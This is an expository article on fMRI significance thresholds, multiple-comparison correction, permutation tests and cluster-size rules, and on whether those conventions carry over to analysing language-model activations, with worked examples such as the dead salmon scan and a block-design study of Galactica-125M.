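# fMRI Thresholds and Similarity Cutoffs Applied to Language Models

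## How fMRI studies set thresholds, and what language model activations are

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Over three decades, neuroscientists have settled on statistical methods for analyzing these large, noisy recordings, along with customary values for the significance level at each point of the image, the minimum size of an active patch, and the percentage of points to keep. In the past few years, some researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the neural networks that produce text in systems such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses the functional localizer, which compares responses to two kinds of stimulus to find the parts of a brain or network that respond more to one of them. *Brain-Inspired Exploration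 of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) and *FNF* (2026) use independent component analysis (ICA), which separates many signals into statistically independent sources.

Researchers who apply fMRI methods to language models tend to keep the cutoffs too. A cutoff chosen for brain images depends on assumptions about scanner noise, image smoothness and how researchers sample the brain, which may or may not hold for a language model.

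### From blood oxygen to a map

Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood. Haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen weakens the magnetic resonance signal, so the signal rises where oxygenated blood arrives. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal starts to rise about two seconds after neurons fire and peaks five to eight seconds after neural activity peaks. In a typical recording, as Lindquist (2008) describes in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, the scanner produces 100 to 2,000 images, one about every two seconds. Each image contains 64 × 64 × 30 voxels, the small blocks of tissue that the scanner measures, each about 3 × 3 × 5 mm. This gives roughly 100,000 time series, one per voxel.

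The task accounts for only a small part of the variation in each series. Heat in the scanner and the body adds random noise, the scanner drifts, and the person's breathing, heartbeat and fidgeting also affect the signal. A scanner that takes one image every two seconds is too slow to track heartbeat and breathing, so they appear as slower fluctuations that make each measurement resemble the one before it.

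Before running any statistics, the researcher corrects for head movement and warps each brain image onto a common template. The warping is imperfect, and people also differ in where in the brain a function is located. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* (Stelzer, Lohmann and colleagues, 2014) cites a memory study in which two people were each scanned twice, months apart. Each person's activation maps stayed fairly similar across the two scans but differed much more from the other person's.

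The software then deliberately blurs the images by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of itself and its surroundings. The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, which researchers describe by its full width at half its maximum height, usually 4 to 12 mm. Blurring averages out random noise wherever the active region is bigger than a voxel, and it hides leftover misalignment between brains. It also makes the image smooth enough for random field theory, a branch of mathematics that many fMRI packages use to set thresholds. Lindquist puts the required smoothness at about three voxel widths. However, blurring makes the location of the signal less precise. Stelzer and colleagues calculate that with a curve only two voxels wide, more than 90 percent of the signal at any location comes from its neighbours. The images are somewhat smooth even before this step, because of blood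 flow and because the earlier corrections interpolate between voxels.

Next the researcher writes down what an active voxel should do. The starting point is a sequence that equals 1 while the stimulus is on and 0 while it is off. Passing this sequence through the standard shape of the blood response gives a predicted time course, with its delay and slow decay. The general linear model then describes the recording at one voxel as

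y = Xβ + ε

where y holds the measurements over time, X has one column of predictions per experimental condition, β says how strongly the voxel follows each prediction, and ε is noise. To compare two conditions, say grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the researcher takes the difference between the two fitted values of β and divides it by its standard error, which comes from the size of the leftover noise. The quotient is a t-value. It converts into a p-value, the probability of a t-value at least that large if the conditions had no different effect. The software repeats the same fit at every voxel, treating each as if it stood alone, and colours in the voxels whose t-value passes a threshold. For a group of people, a second model takes each person's fitted β as a single observation.

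### Multiple comparisons and the dead salmon

Suppose none of 100,000 voxels responds to the task and the threshold is p < 0.001. On average, 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 voxels will pass anyway. Correlation between neighbouring voxels does not change that average, but it makes the false positives cluster, so they look more like an active brain area than scattered voxels would.

Researchers correct for this in two main ways. Some control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the image. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the desired rate by the number of tests, so a rate of 0.05 across 100,000 tests gives a threshold of p < 0.0000005. This threshold is valid whether or not the voxels are independent, but it is stricter than necessary for smooth images, because tests on neighbouring voxels are partly redundant. With random field theory,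 researchers estimate how smooth the image is and calculate a threshold from the much smaller number of roughly independent patches.

Other studies control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared active. The usual procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m voxels' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than k/m times the tolerated rate, and declares the voxels up to that rank active. The threshold is therefore looser when the response is strong and widespread.

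*The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging* (Bennett, Wolford and Miller, 2009) uses a simulation to illustrate the tradeoff between detecting signal and avoiding false positives. The simulated image had 10,000 noisy pixels, including a square of 2,500 that contained signal. An uncorrected threshold of p < 0.05 found 80 percent of the signal, but about 375 of the 7,500 empty pixels should pass it by chance. Bonferroni correction produced no false positives but found 16 percent of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate at 0.05 found 54 percent of the signal, and 4.9 percent of the accepted pixels were false positives.

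The best-known demonstration of the problem is a scan of a dead salmon about 18 inches long, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported in a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, alternating ten seconds of pictures with twelve of rest, and asked it to judge what emotion the person in the photograph was feeling. They blurred the scans with an 8 mm kernel, fitted the linear model and kept voxels with t above 3.15 (p < 0.001) in groups of at least three. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxel passed, even with the tolerated rate relaxed from 0.05 to 0.25.

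At that level, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen is not surprising in blurred data, where one noisy voxel can push its neighbours above the threshold. The team also did not correct for the correlation between successive measurements, which may have inflated some of the t-values. The scan shows that a commonly used pipeline can report a plausible patch of activity where there is none, though one scan of one fish cannot show how often published maps are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, with randomly initialised networks in place of the fish.

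The salmon study targeted the practice of skipping correction and instead pairing a fixed threshold, often p < 0.001, with a minimum cluster of around ten adjacent voxels. Many researchers did this because they reasoned that noise seldom pushes ten neighbouring voxels past the threshold at once. In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues objected that researchers used the same two numbers for searches of 15,000 voxels and of 45,000, and that these could not be right for both. Bennett, Wolford and Miller trace the usual justification to a 1995 study by Forman and colleagues, which used two-dimensional slices, although people later applied it to three-dimensional volumes. They also mention two research groups that used the same software to calculate the cluster size their data required, and one needed 10 voxels while the other needed 81.

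In 2008, 143 of 490 papers with a linear-model analysis in five journals (29 percent) did not correct for multiple comparisons, according to a count in the salmon article. The uncorrected share ranged from about 25 percent in *Human Brain Mapping* to 40 percent in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, which had only 25 papers in the count. Bennett, Wolford and Miller give a narrower range, 25 to 30 percent in each of six journals. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 presenters had corrected. Uncorrected results have since become less common. In *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, Yeung (2018) found them in 17 of 388 papers from 2017, or 4.4 percent.

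In 2009 Lieberman and Cunningham defended uncorrected thresholds, recommending p < 0.005 with a cluster of 10 or 20 voxels. They argued that strict correction hides real but modest effects, and that later studies and meta-analyses will weed out false positives. Bennett, Wolford and Miller disagreed in the same issue of the journal, arguing that failed replications are hard to publish, so published false positives tend to stay in the literature. Yeung (2024), in *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, examined 225 articles from 2019 to 2022 and found that 108 relied on an uncorrected threshold with a cluster size. None of the 108 combined the recommended cutoffs with the voxel size and blurring width that Lieberman and Cunningham had assumed in deriving them.

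A properly calculated cutoff can look just like a copied one. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) show a map with a threshold of p = 0.001 and a cluster threshold of 40 voxels, a combination that holds the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. The thresholded map shows a single patch, on the right side of the brain, but the full data also contain a weaker response on the left. Taylor and colleagues object to deleting results below the cutoff and would rather fade them.

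### The permutation test

A t-test gets its null distribution, the values the statistic would take if there were no effect, from a formula. A permutation test builds the distribution out of the data. Say a voxel responded more strongly on 20 trials with faces than on 20 trials with houses. If the pictures make no difference, the labels "face" and "house" are arbitrary. So the researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the difference between the two groups, and does this B times over. The p-value is

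p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where b is the number of shuffled values at least as large as the observed one.

The formula adds one to both counts because the real labelling is itself one of the possible labellings. With no effect, the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so the chance that b or fewer shuffled values exceed it is (b + 1) / (B + 1). Some software leaves the ones out and reports b / B. By the formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010), a test that does this with 20 shuffles and a nominal level of 5 percent has a false positive rate of 2/21, about 9.5 percent. More shuffles reduce this error for a single test, but the problem remains when many tests are run. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and those p-values will still be zero after any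 correction for multiple comparisons.

With the right formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles, so 999 shuffles can reach only 0.001. Getting under the Bonferroni threshold for 100,000 voxels would take about two million. The maximum statistic method needs fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest value in the whole image, then sets the threshold at the level that 5 percent of these maxima exceed. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on a related kind of brain imaging, explains that this works because there is a false positive somewhere in the image exactly when the largest value passes the threshold. Each shuffle moves whole images, which preserves the correlation between voxels, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the smoothness.

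The test depends on exchangeability, which Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) define in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* as the condition that rearranging the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged when there is no effect. A single person's fMRI series does not meet this condition, because each image resembles the one before it and shuffling the images destroys that resemblance. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* instead shuffles the trial labels and keeps the images in order, which is valid if the experimenter randomised the trials and spaced them far enough apart. A second variable can also break exchangeability. In a comparison of men and women where age also affects the brain, the raw data are not exchangeable even if sex has no effect. The usual remedy is to remove the estimated effect of age and shuffle what remains. This makes the test approximate,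 but Winkler and colleagues found in simulations that it controls false positives well.

### What a transformer's activations are

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. This list is the token's residual stream, a term that later papers usually credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read from the stream and add their output back into it (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Attention brings in information from the same token and the ones before it, and the MLP works on one token at a time.

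Inside the MLP, the model expands the list x into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function φ to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length:

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The W's and b's are numbers learned in training. An MLP neuron is one entry of the middle list, φ(W_in x + b_in), as defined in *Distributed Specialization* (2025). Llama and related models compute the middle list as the product of two projections, σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x, and the neurons are the entries of that product. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can also mean a single dimension of any activation. "Unit" is the safer general word because it covers both MLP neurons and coordinates of the residual stream.

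The activations of one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each unit. An fMRI recording has the same form, with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel, so it is natural to analyze activations with the same software. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 768 residual stream coordinates and 3,072 MLP neurons. Its 36,864 MLP neurons are fewer than the voxels in a brain scan, but still enough to cause the same multiple comparisons problem.

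Two properties of the table matter for any threshold. First, the rows from one text depend on each other because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so, like successive brain images, they can't be assumed to be exchangeable. Second, some columns are more natural units than others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that MLP neurons form a privileged basis because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to align with particular neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. In principle, one could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match, which would change the units but leave the model the same, although quirks of training do single out some axes in practice. A list of the most selective residual stream units therefore partly reflects the choice of axes.

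The conventions that researchers have carried over to such tables each answer to some property of brain recordings:

| Convention | Feature of brain data behind it |
|---|---|
| Significance level at each voxel, such as p < 0.001 | Noise from the scanner and the body, so that a repeat of the same scan gives different values |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | Up to 100,000 voxels tested at once |
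| Gaussian blurring and a minimum cluster size | Neighbouring voxels rise and fall together |
| Functional localizer that keeps the most responsive few percent | The same function sits in somewhat different places in different people |
| ICA with a cutoff on each component's map | Each voxel records a mixture of several sources |
| Noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model of the brain could reach | Measurement noise that no model can predict |

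## What a p-value measures when the recording has no noise

An fMRI scanner gives two different readings when a person sees the same photograph twice, because the noise (the ε in the linear model) changes from moment to moment. A p-value at one voxel is therefore meaningful even for one person and one pair of pictures.

A language model with fixed weights has no equivalent of this noise. A forward pass, which is one run of a text through all the network's layers, consists of multiplications, additions and fixed nonlinear functions. Running the same sentence through the model a thousand times therefore gives the same activation each time. The standard deviation across these runs is zero, so a t-value, which divides by it, is undefined. Researchers can still compute t-values from activations by running many different texts, and the ε in their statistical models then stands for differences between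 texts.

### Rounding error

A forward pass does have one small source of variation. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces most of the variation that users notice to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects the order of additions, and on a shared server it depends on how many other people are sending requests.

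The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

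Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model chooses, after which the texts diverge. Researchers can avoid this by running fixed texts through their own copy of the model, in the same batches and on the same hardware and software. A p-value based on rounding error would be of little use anyway, because nobody studies a unit to find out whether its response to a sentence exceeds the rounding error.

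Statisticians met the same situation in programs that simulate physical processes, such as airflow over a wing. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that rerunning such a program with the same inputs gives identical observations. Any probability statement then needs another source of randomness. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, describe two approaches. The Bayesian approach treats the program as a random draw from a large family of possible functions. The other chooses the inputs at random and treats the program as deterministic. A t-test on activations takes the second approach and assumes random inputs, whether or not the researcher drew the texts at random.

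### What can still vary

The choice of texts is usually the main source of randomness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the statistics for evaluations, the question sets on which developers score language models, and the same reasoning applies to activations. Miller imagines that the questions come from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. The score on question i is

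s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. The variance of the mean score over n independent questions is then

(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i. The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the sampling of answers. When a researcher records activations on fixed texts, the second term is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. The p-value supports a conclusion about other texts of the same kind, in this one network.

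If the model writes the text itself, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities, the second term returns. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library of the same name for analysing evaluations, warns that two scores of the same model obtained this way can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging K answers per question divides the second term by K but leaves the first unchanged. In an example of Miller's, each answer is right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

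Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness from the answers. In the same example, this raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, because every question now has an average score of 0 or 1. A single answer at the normal temperature already had a total variance of 1/4, so the change doesn't reduce the total variance, and the researcher has studied the model under different conditions.

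Training is also partly random. A random seed sets the network's initial weights and often the order of its training texts, and a second run with another seed produces a different network. Neuron 1,204 of layer 6 in the first network has no particular relation to neuron 1,204 of layer 6 in the second. A test across 1,000 sentences in one network therefore cannot show that an architecture tends to develop a certain kind of unit. That claim needs several trained networks, with each one counted as a single observation, the way a group fMRI study counts each person. (Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights is a different exercise, which measures how much of a result training accounts for.)

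### Stimuli as a sample

Suppose a psycholinguist finds that 30 people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs. If the analysis treats only the people as a sample, it shows that other people would probably read these ten nouns faster than these ten verbs. It does not show that people read nouns faster than verbs in general, because a few of the chosen nouns may be unusually easy. Edmund Coleman raised this objection in 1964, and Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. An analysis takes the levels of a fixed effect (here, the words) as given, and treats the levels of a random effect (here, the people) as a sample from a larger population.

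Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no true effect to measure the false positive rates of four tests. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among items, could have false positive rates at least ten times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both were very conservative when either kind of variation was small. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed language experiments.

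It had much less effect on brain imaging. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined 100 randomly chosen fMRI experiments and found that 63 used several stimuli and were clearly intended to generalise beyond them. They knew of no fMRI study addressing a question about the brain that treated both people and stimuli as samples. The standard model lets the response to a category of stimuli vary between people, but not between stimuli within the category. Westfall and colleagues added a term s_j for each stimulus j, shared by everyone who saw it, and estimated how much these terms vary.

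They applied the model to scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and 3 geometric shapes. In the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the standard analysis gave z = 26 for faces against shapes and z = 3.3 for angry against fearful faces. With the new term, these fell to 2.8 and 0.7. Of 100 regions across the whole brain, 59 passed z = 3 for faces against shapes in the standard analysis, but only 2 did with the new term. The fusiform face area, which is known for responding to faces, had scored z = 31 but no longer passed. Its response varies so much from face to face that 20 faces, compared with 3 shapes, were too few to establish the average.

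Adding participants does not help, because it only makes the measured response to the same 20 faces more precise. In simulations with a nominal false positive rate of 0.001, Westfall and colleagues found actual rates from about 0.01 to 0.4. Using more stimuli helps. In another task from the same collection, participants solved arithmetic problems from a pool of over 7,000 and listened to stories. Nearly everyone heard the same six stories. Adding the stimulus term reduced the average z by 4 percent for the arithmetic and by 45 percent for the stories.

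An analysis of one language model can avoid the fallacy with an ordinary t-test across texts, which treats the texts as the sample if each text contributes one number per unit. The fallacy recurs when the researcher counts something smaller than a text, such as a token or one of several sampled answers, or when the texts are near copies. If the template drives the response, 500 sentences built by filling names into five templates are closer to five stimuli than to 500.

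### When there is nothing left to sample

Westfall and colleagues make an exception for stimuli that exhaust the population of interest, and give the example of a study that uses every single-digit number. An fMRI study of this kind still needs a test, because the scanner is noisy and the participants are a sample. Neither applies to a language model. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, so a researcher can run all 100 addition problems through a network and compute a neuron's average response to sums above ten and to the rest. The difference between these averages is exact for that network, so it has no standard error, and there is no larger population for a p-value to refer to.

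The same holds for a claim that is only about how a model behaves on one particular benchmark or list of prompts. The 100 addition problems cover every pair of digits but not every way of asking ("3 + 4 =", "What is three plus four?"), so a conclusion about addition in general still depends on a sample of phrasings. But a researcher who records every neuron in a network has the complete set, and needs no test to generalise from some neurons to others.

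### Significance grows with the sample

When texts are a sample, a significance test is valid, but its result depends heavily on how many texts the researcher ran. Suppose a unit's activation has standard deviation σ within each of two kinds of text, and the two averages differ by dσ. The number d is the effect size. With n texts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n), and dividing the difference by it gives on average

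t = d√(n/2)

An effect of d = 0.1 is very small. If the activations are normally distributed, a random text of the favoured kind produces a higher activation than a random text of the other kind only 53 percent of the time. The next table shows the t-value such a unit would get and the smallest effect that would pass a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 across the 36,864 MLP neurons of the smallest GPT-2.

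| Texts of each kind (n) | t for d = 0.1 | Smallest d that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 22.4 | 0.02 |

Every row describes the same unit, which is indistinguishable from chance at 240 texts but passes the significance threshold easily at 10,000, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Each extra fMRI trial requires more scanner time and more of a participant's patience, but a language model can process 10,000 short texts in minutes.

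Ecologists have faced the same problem with simulations. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, argue that a modeller can choose the p-value by choosing the number of runs. They discuss a simulated reef in which another team compared three assumptions about how lobsters hunt sea urchins. With about 24,000 simulations, the difference had p below 10⁻¹⁵, but the team sensibly concluded from the output that the assumption made little difference. If we treat the test as a simple comparison of three groups, the assumption accounts for about half a percent of the variation. White and colleagues also object that the null hypothesis was false from the start, since the programmer had put different equations into the three versions. They recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter,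 then reporting the size of the observed difference.

Their second objection applies only in part to language models. Nobody programs a neuron to respond differently to sentences and to lists of nonwords, so whether it does is a real question. But each neuron depends, through the layers below, on almost everything in the input, so its average responses to two broad kinds of text are very unlikely to be exactly equal. With enough texts, nearly every neuron should show a significant difference.

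Something similar happens in brains. Stelzer and colleagues note that repeating a stimulus more times would raise the signal relative to the noise, so more voxels would count as active. Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues (2012), in *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics*, used a simple visual task with very low noise and found signal changes that followed the task's timing in over 95 percent of the brain. They attribute the sparseness of ordinary fMRI maps to high noise and overly strict assumptions about the shape of the response. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023) reports significant changes in nearly all regions, including some that nobody expects to take part in the task, although the strongest changes were in the expected regions.

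A threshold of p < 0.001 has two effects in fMRI. It limits false positives, and because scans are short and noisy, it also removes weak responses, which is why the resulting map looks like a small set of specialised areas. The second effect depends on a small sample. At 10,000 texts per condition, any difference larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation passes the same threshold, so a researcher who wants strongly selective units has to set a minimum effect size separately.

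### Tokens from one text

The value of n also depends on what counts as an observation. A set of 100 texts with 500 tokens each gives 50,000 rows of activations, but n in the formula should not be 50,000, because tokens from the same text are not independent observations. They are linked through attention and share a topic, a style and much of their vocabulary.

The cost of this dependence has a simple form if all texts have m tokens and any two tokens of one text have correlation ρ. The sum of m activations, each with variance σ², has a variance made up of m terms equal to σ² and m(m − 1) terms equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the text's average:

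(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent tokens would give σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the effective number of observations, and dividing a naive t-value by the square root of the design effect gives roughly the correct t-value. The effective number of observations equals the number of tokens when ρ = 0 and falls to the number of texts when ρ = 1. In long texts, even a weak correlation reduces it substantially. For m = 500 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so the 50,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones.

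Real correlations are less uniform than the formula assumes, since neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones do. The formula also assumes that a whole text belongs to one condition. If nouns are compared with verbs from the same sentences, whatever the tokens of a sentence share partly cancels out, and the loss is smaller.

Miller reports the same effect in Anthropic models' scores on evaluation questions that come in groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A standard error that allows for the grouping is 3.05 times the naive one, so the design effect is about 9.3 and, with an average of 16 questions per passage, ρ is roughly 0.5. For MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages each, the ratio is 1.88 and ρ is about 0.3. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio is only 1.10. These are correlations between scores, and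 correlations between activations may be quite different, but the examples show that ρ can vary a lot between datasets, so researchers have to measure it.

### An early transfer from fMRI

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the classic fMRI block design to a language model almost unchanged. They used Galactica-125M, a small Meta model built for scientific text. Each experiment alternated between 11 "off" blocks with prompts on miscellaneous subjects and 10 "on" blocks with prompts on one field: political science, medical imaging, paleontology, archeology or pathology. ChatGPT wrote the prompts. In each block the model received one prompt and generated up to 10 tokens, and the researchers saved 259,744 layer outputs for every token. They joined each experiment's tokens into a time series and fitted a linear model to each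 output, with a baseline and a variable equal to 1 in "on" blocks and 0 in "off" blocks. An output counted as active if it passed a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of p = 0.0001. They ran the full set of experiments five times with different prompts.

Nencka and colleagues argue that recording from a language model involves fewer confounds than fMRI. A voxel averages over thousands of neurons along with blood vessels and other tissue, whereas they could record each model output separately. The BOLD signal lags behind neural activity and sometimes does not track it at all, while a layer output responds to the prompt directly. Both points are correct and make an active output easier to interpret than an active voxel, but they do not affect the validity of the p-value, which depends on whether the rows of the time series are independent. They concede that attention may introduce correlation over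 time, but their linear model does not account for it.

If p = 0.0001 is treated as the family-wise level across 259,744 outputs, each output must reach p < 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or |z| above about 6.3. An experiment has at most 210 tokens, so an output can reach this only if its averages in the two conditions differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. With so few tokens, the threshold screened out weak effects, as it does in fMRI.

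Dependence between tokens is the larger concern. All 10 tokens of a block follow from one prompt, and each becomes part of the input for the next. If the correlation ρ within a block were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 210 tokens would be equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The z-values would be too large by a factor of √5.5, about 2.3, so the effective cutoff would be 2.7 instead of 6.3. About 2,000 outputs would then pass by chance, although the threshold was meant to produce any false positives in only one of 10,000 experiments. The 0.5 is an assumption, though, and the result is very sensitive to it. With ρ = 0.1, the effective cutoff would be about 4.5, and only one or two outputs would pass by chance.

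The study includes two controls for this. In one experiment, both the "on" and the "off" prompts were miscellaneous, so any active output was a false positive. In another, the "on" prompts were strings of random words. Nencka and colleagues describe the activity in these runs as "quite limited", which suggests that the dependence was not severe, although even 2,000 active outputs would be less than one percent of the total. The random words are a weaker control because they differ from coherent prompts, and a sensitive method might detect the difference.

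They then looked for outputs that were active in at least three of four runs, and found none in either random experiment. This is reassuring about the three-in-four rule, but it is weak evidence about the threshold. Even at the pessimistic ρ of 0.5, about 0.8 percent of outputs would pass the threshold by chance in any one run. If the false positives were independent across runs, we would expect fewer than one output in the whole network to pass in at least three of four.

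The same arithmetic supports the study's main result. Each of the five fields had outputs that recurred across runs with different prompts, which false positives of this kind would almost never do. When the researchers held out the fifth run and measured how much of each field's set was active in it, the correct field had the largest share in all five cases. Medical imaging and pathology overlapped the most, as expected from their subject matter. Recurrence across different prompts is direct evidence that the response generalises to new stimuli, at least to other short prompts that ChatGPT would write on these subjects, and it does not depend on a value for ρ within a block.

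## Spatial smoothing and cluster-size rules

The smoothness of an image affects how often noise pushes a whole cluster of voxels over a threshold. In a very smooth image, a single chance peak can cover dozens of voxels, so a researcher has to estimate the smoothness before choosing a minimum cluster size.

### From smoothness to a cluster size

Random field theory measures an image in resels (resolution elements), which are blocks whose sides equal the full width at half maximum (FWHM) of the image's smoothness. *Thresholding with Random Field Theory*, a tutorial from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, gives the example of a 128 × 128 pixel image with a smoothness of 8 pixels FWHM, which has 16 × 16 = 256 resels. A Bonferroni correction for all 16,384 pixels requires z = 4.52. If the image consisted of 256 uniform squares with independent noise in each, z = 3.55 would be enough.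 Gaussian blurring averages continuously across the image, so the resels are not separate tests, and the theory gives a threshold of z = 4.06.

The calculation uses the Euler characteristic, which at high thresholds is roughly the number of separate blobs above the threshold. In a large two-dimensional image of R resels with no signal, its expected value at threshold z is about

R × (4 ln 2) / (2π)^(3/2) × z × e^(−z²/2)

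For 256 resels this gives 2.8 blobs at z = 2.75 and 0.06 at z = 4. An expected count as small as 0.06 nearly equals the probability of seeing any blob, so the threshold for a family-wise error rate of 5 percent is the z at which the expected count falls to 0.05.

Cluster sizes take a few more steps, which Ostwald, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Random field theory-based p-values*, document for SPM, the most widely used fMRI package. Dividing the expected number of voxels above the threshold by the expected number of clusters, C, gives the average size m of a chance cluster. In three dimensions, the probability that a chance cluster has at least k voxels is

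P(K ≥ k) = exp(−κ k^(2/3)), where κ = (1.33 / m)^(2/3)

and the probability that the largest cluster in the brain has at least k voxels is

1 − exp(−C × P(K ≥ k))

One example is a scan of 16 people with 161,103 voxels, each 2 mm wide, and a smoothness of about 12 mm, or roughly 700 resels. At p < 0.001, SPM's output implies about 12 chance clusters in a brain with no effect, with an average size of 15 voxels. By the formulas above, a cluster needs about 144 voxels to hold the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. The popular ten-voxel minimum would admit at least one chance cluster more than 99 percent of the time.

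These formulas assume that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve and that the smoothness is the same throughout the brain. They also need a first threshold high enough that each cluster has only one peak. SPM estimates the smoothness from differences between adjacent voxels, so the curve is fitted to the data only at short range and relies on the Gaussian assumption at longer distances.

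### Resting brains and pretended tasks

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested these assumptions on public scans of healthy people at rest. They analysed the scans as if each person had been doing a task, such as ten seconds of activity alternating with ten seconds of rest. They drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and tested either for activation in the whole group or for a difference between its two halves. Since nobody had done a task, every significant result was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings in three common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, and counted how many analyses produced a significant result.

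The actual family-wise error rate for clusters reached 60 percent in this preprint and 70 percent in the published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), when the nominal rate was 5 percent and the first threshold was p < 0.01. With a first threshold of p < 0.001, the rate was much lower but usually still above 5 percent. Tests of individual voxels stayed within the nominal rate and were often too strict. Eklund and colleagues also tested the popular rule of p < 0.001 with a minimum of ten 2 mm voxels, which produced at least one false cluster in 50 to 90 percent of analyses with every tool except one of FSL's.

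The main cause of the false clusters was the assumption that spatial correlation follows a Gaussian curve. The measured correlation did so over short distances but had a much longer tail. The tail matters most at a low first threshold, which produces wide clusters. Smoothness also varied across the brain, and false clusters were most common where it was highest. A permutation test assumes neither a Gaussian curve nor uniform smoothness, and it held the error rate near 5 percent in all comparisons between two groups. In real task data from a study of word and object processing, one cluster had p = 0.018 by random field theory and p = 0.249 by permutation.

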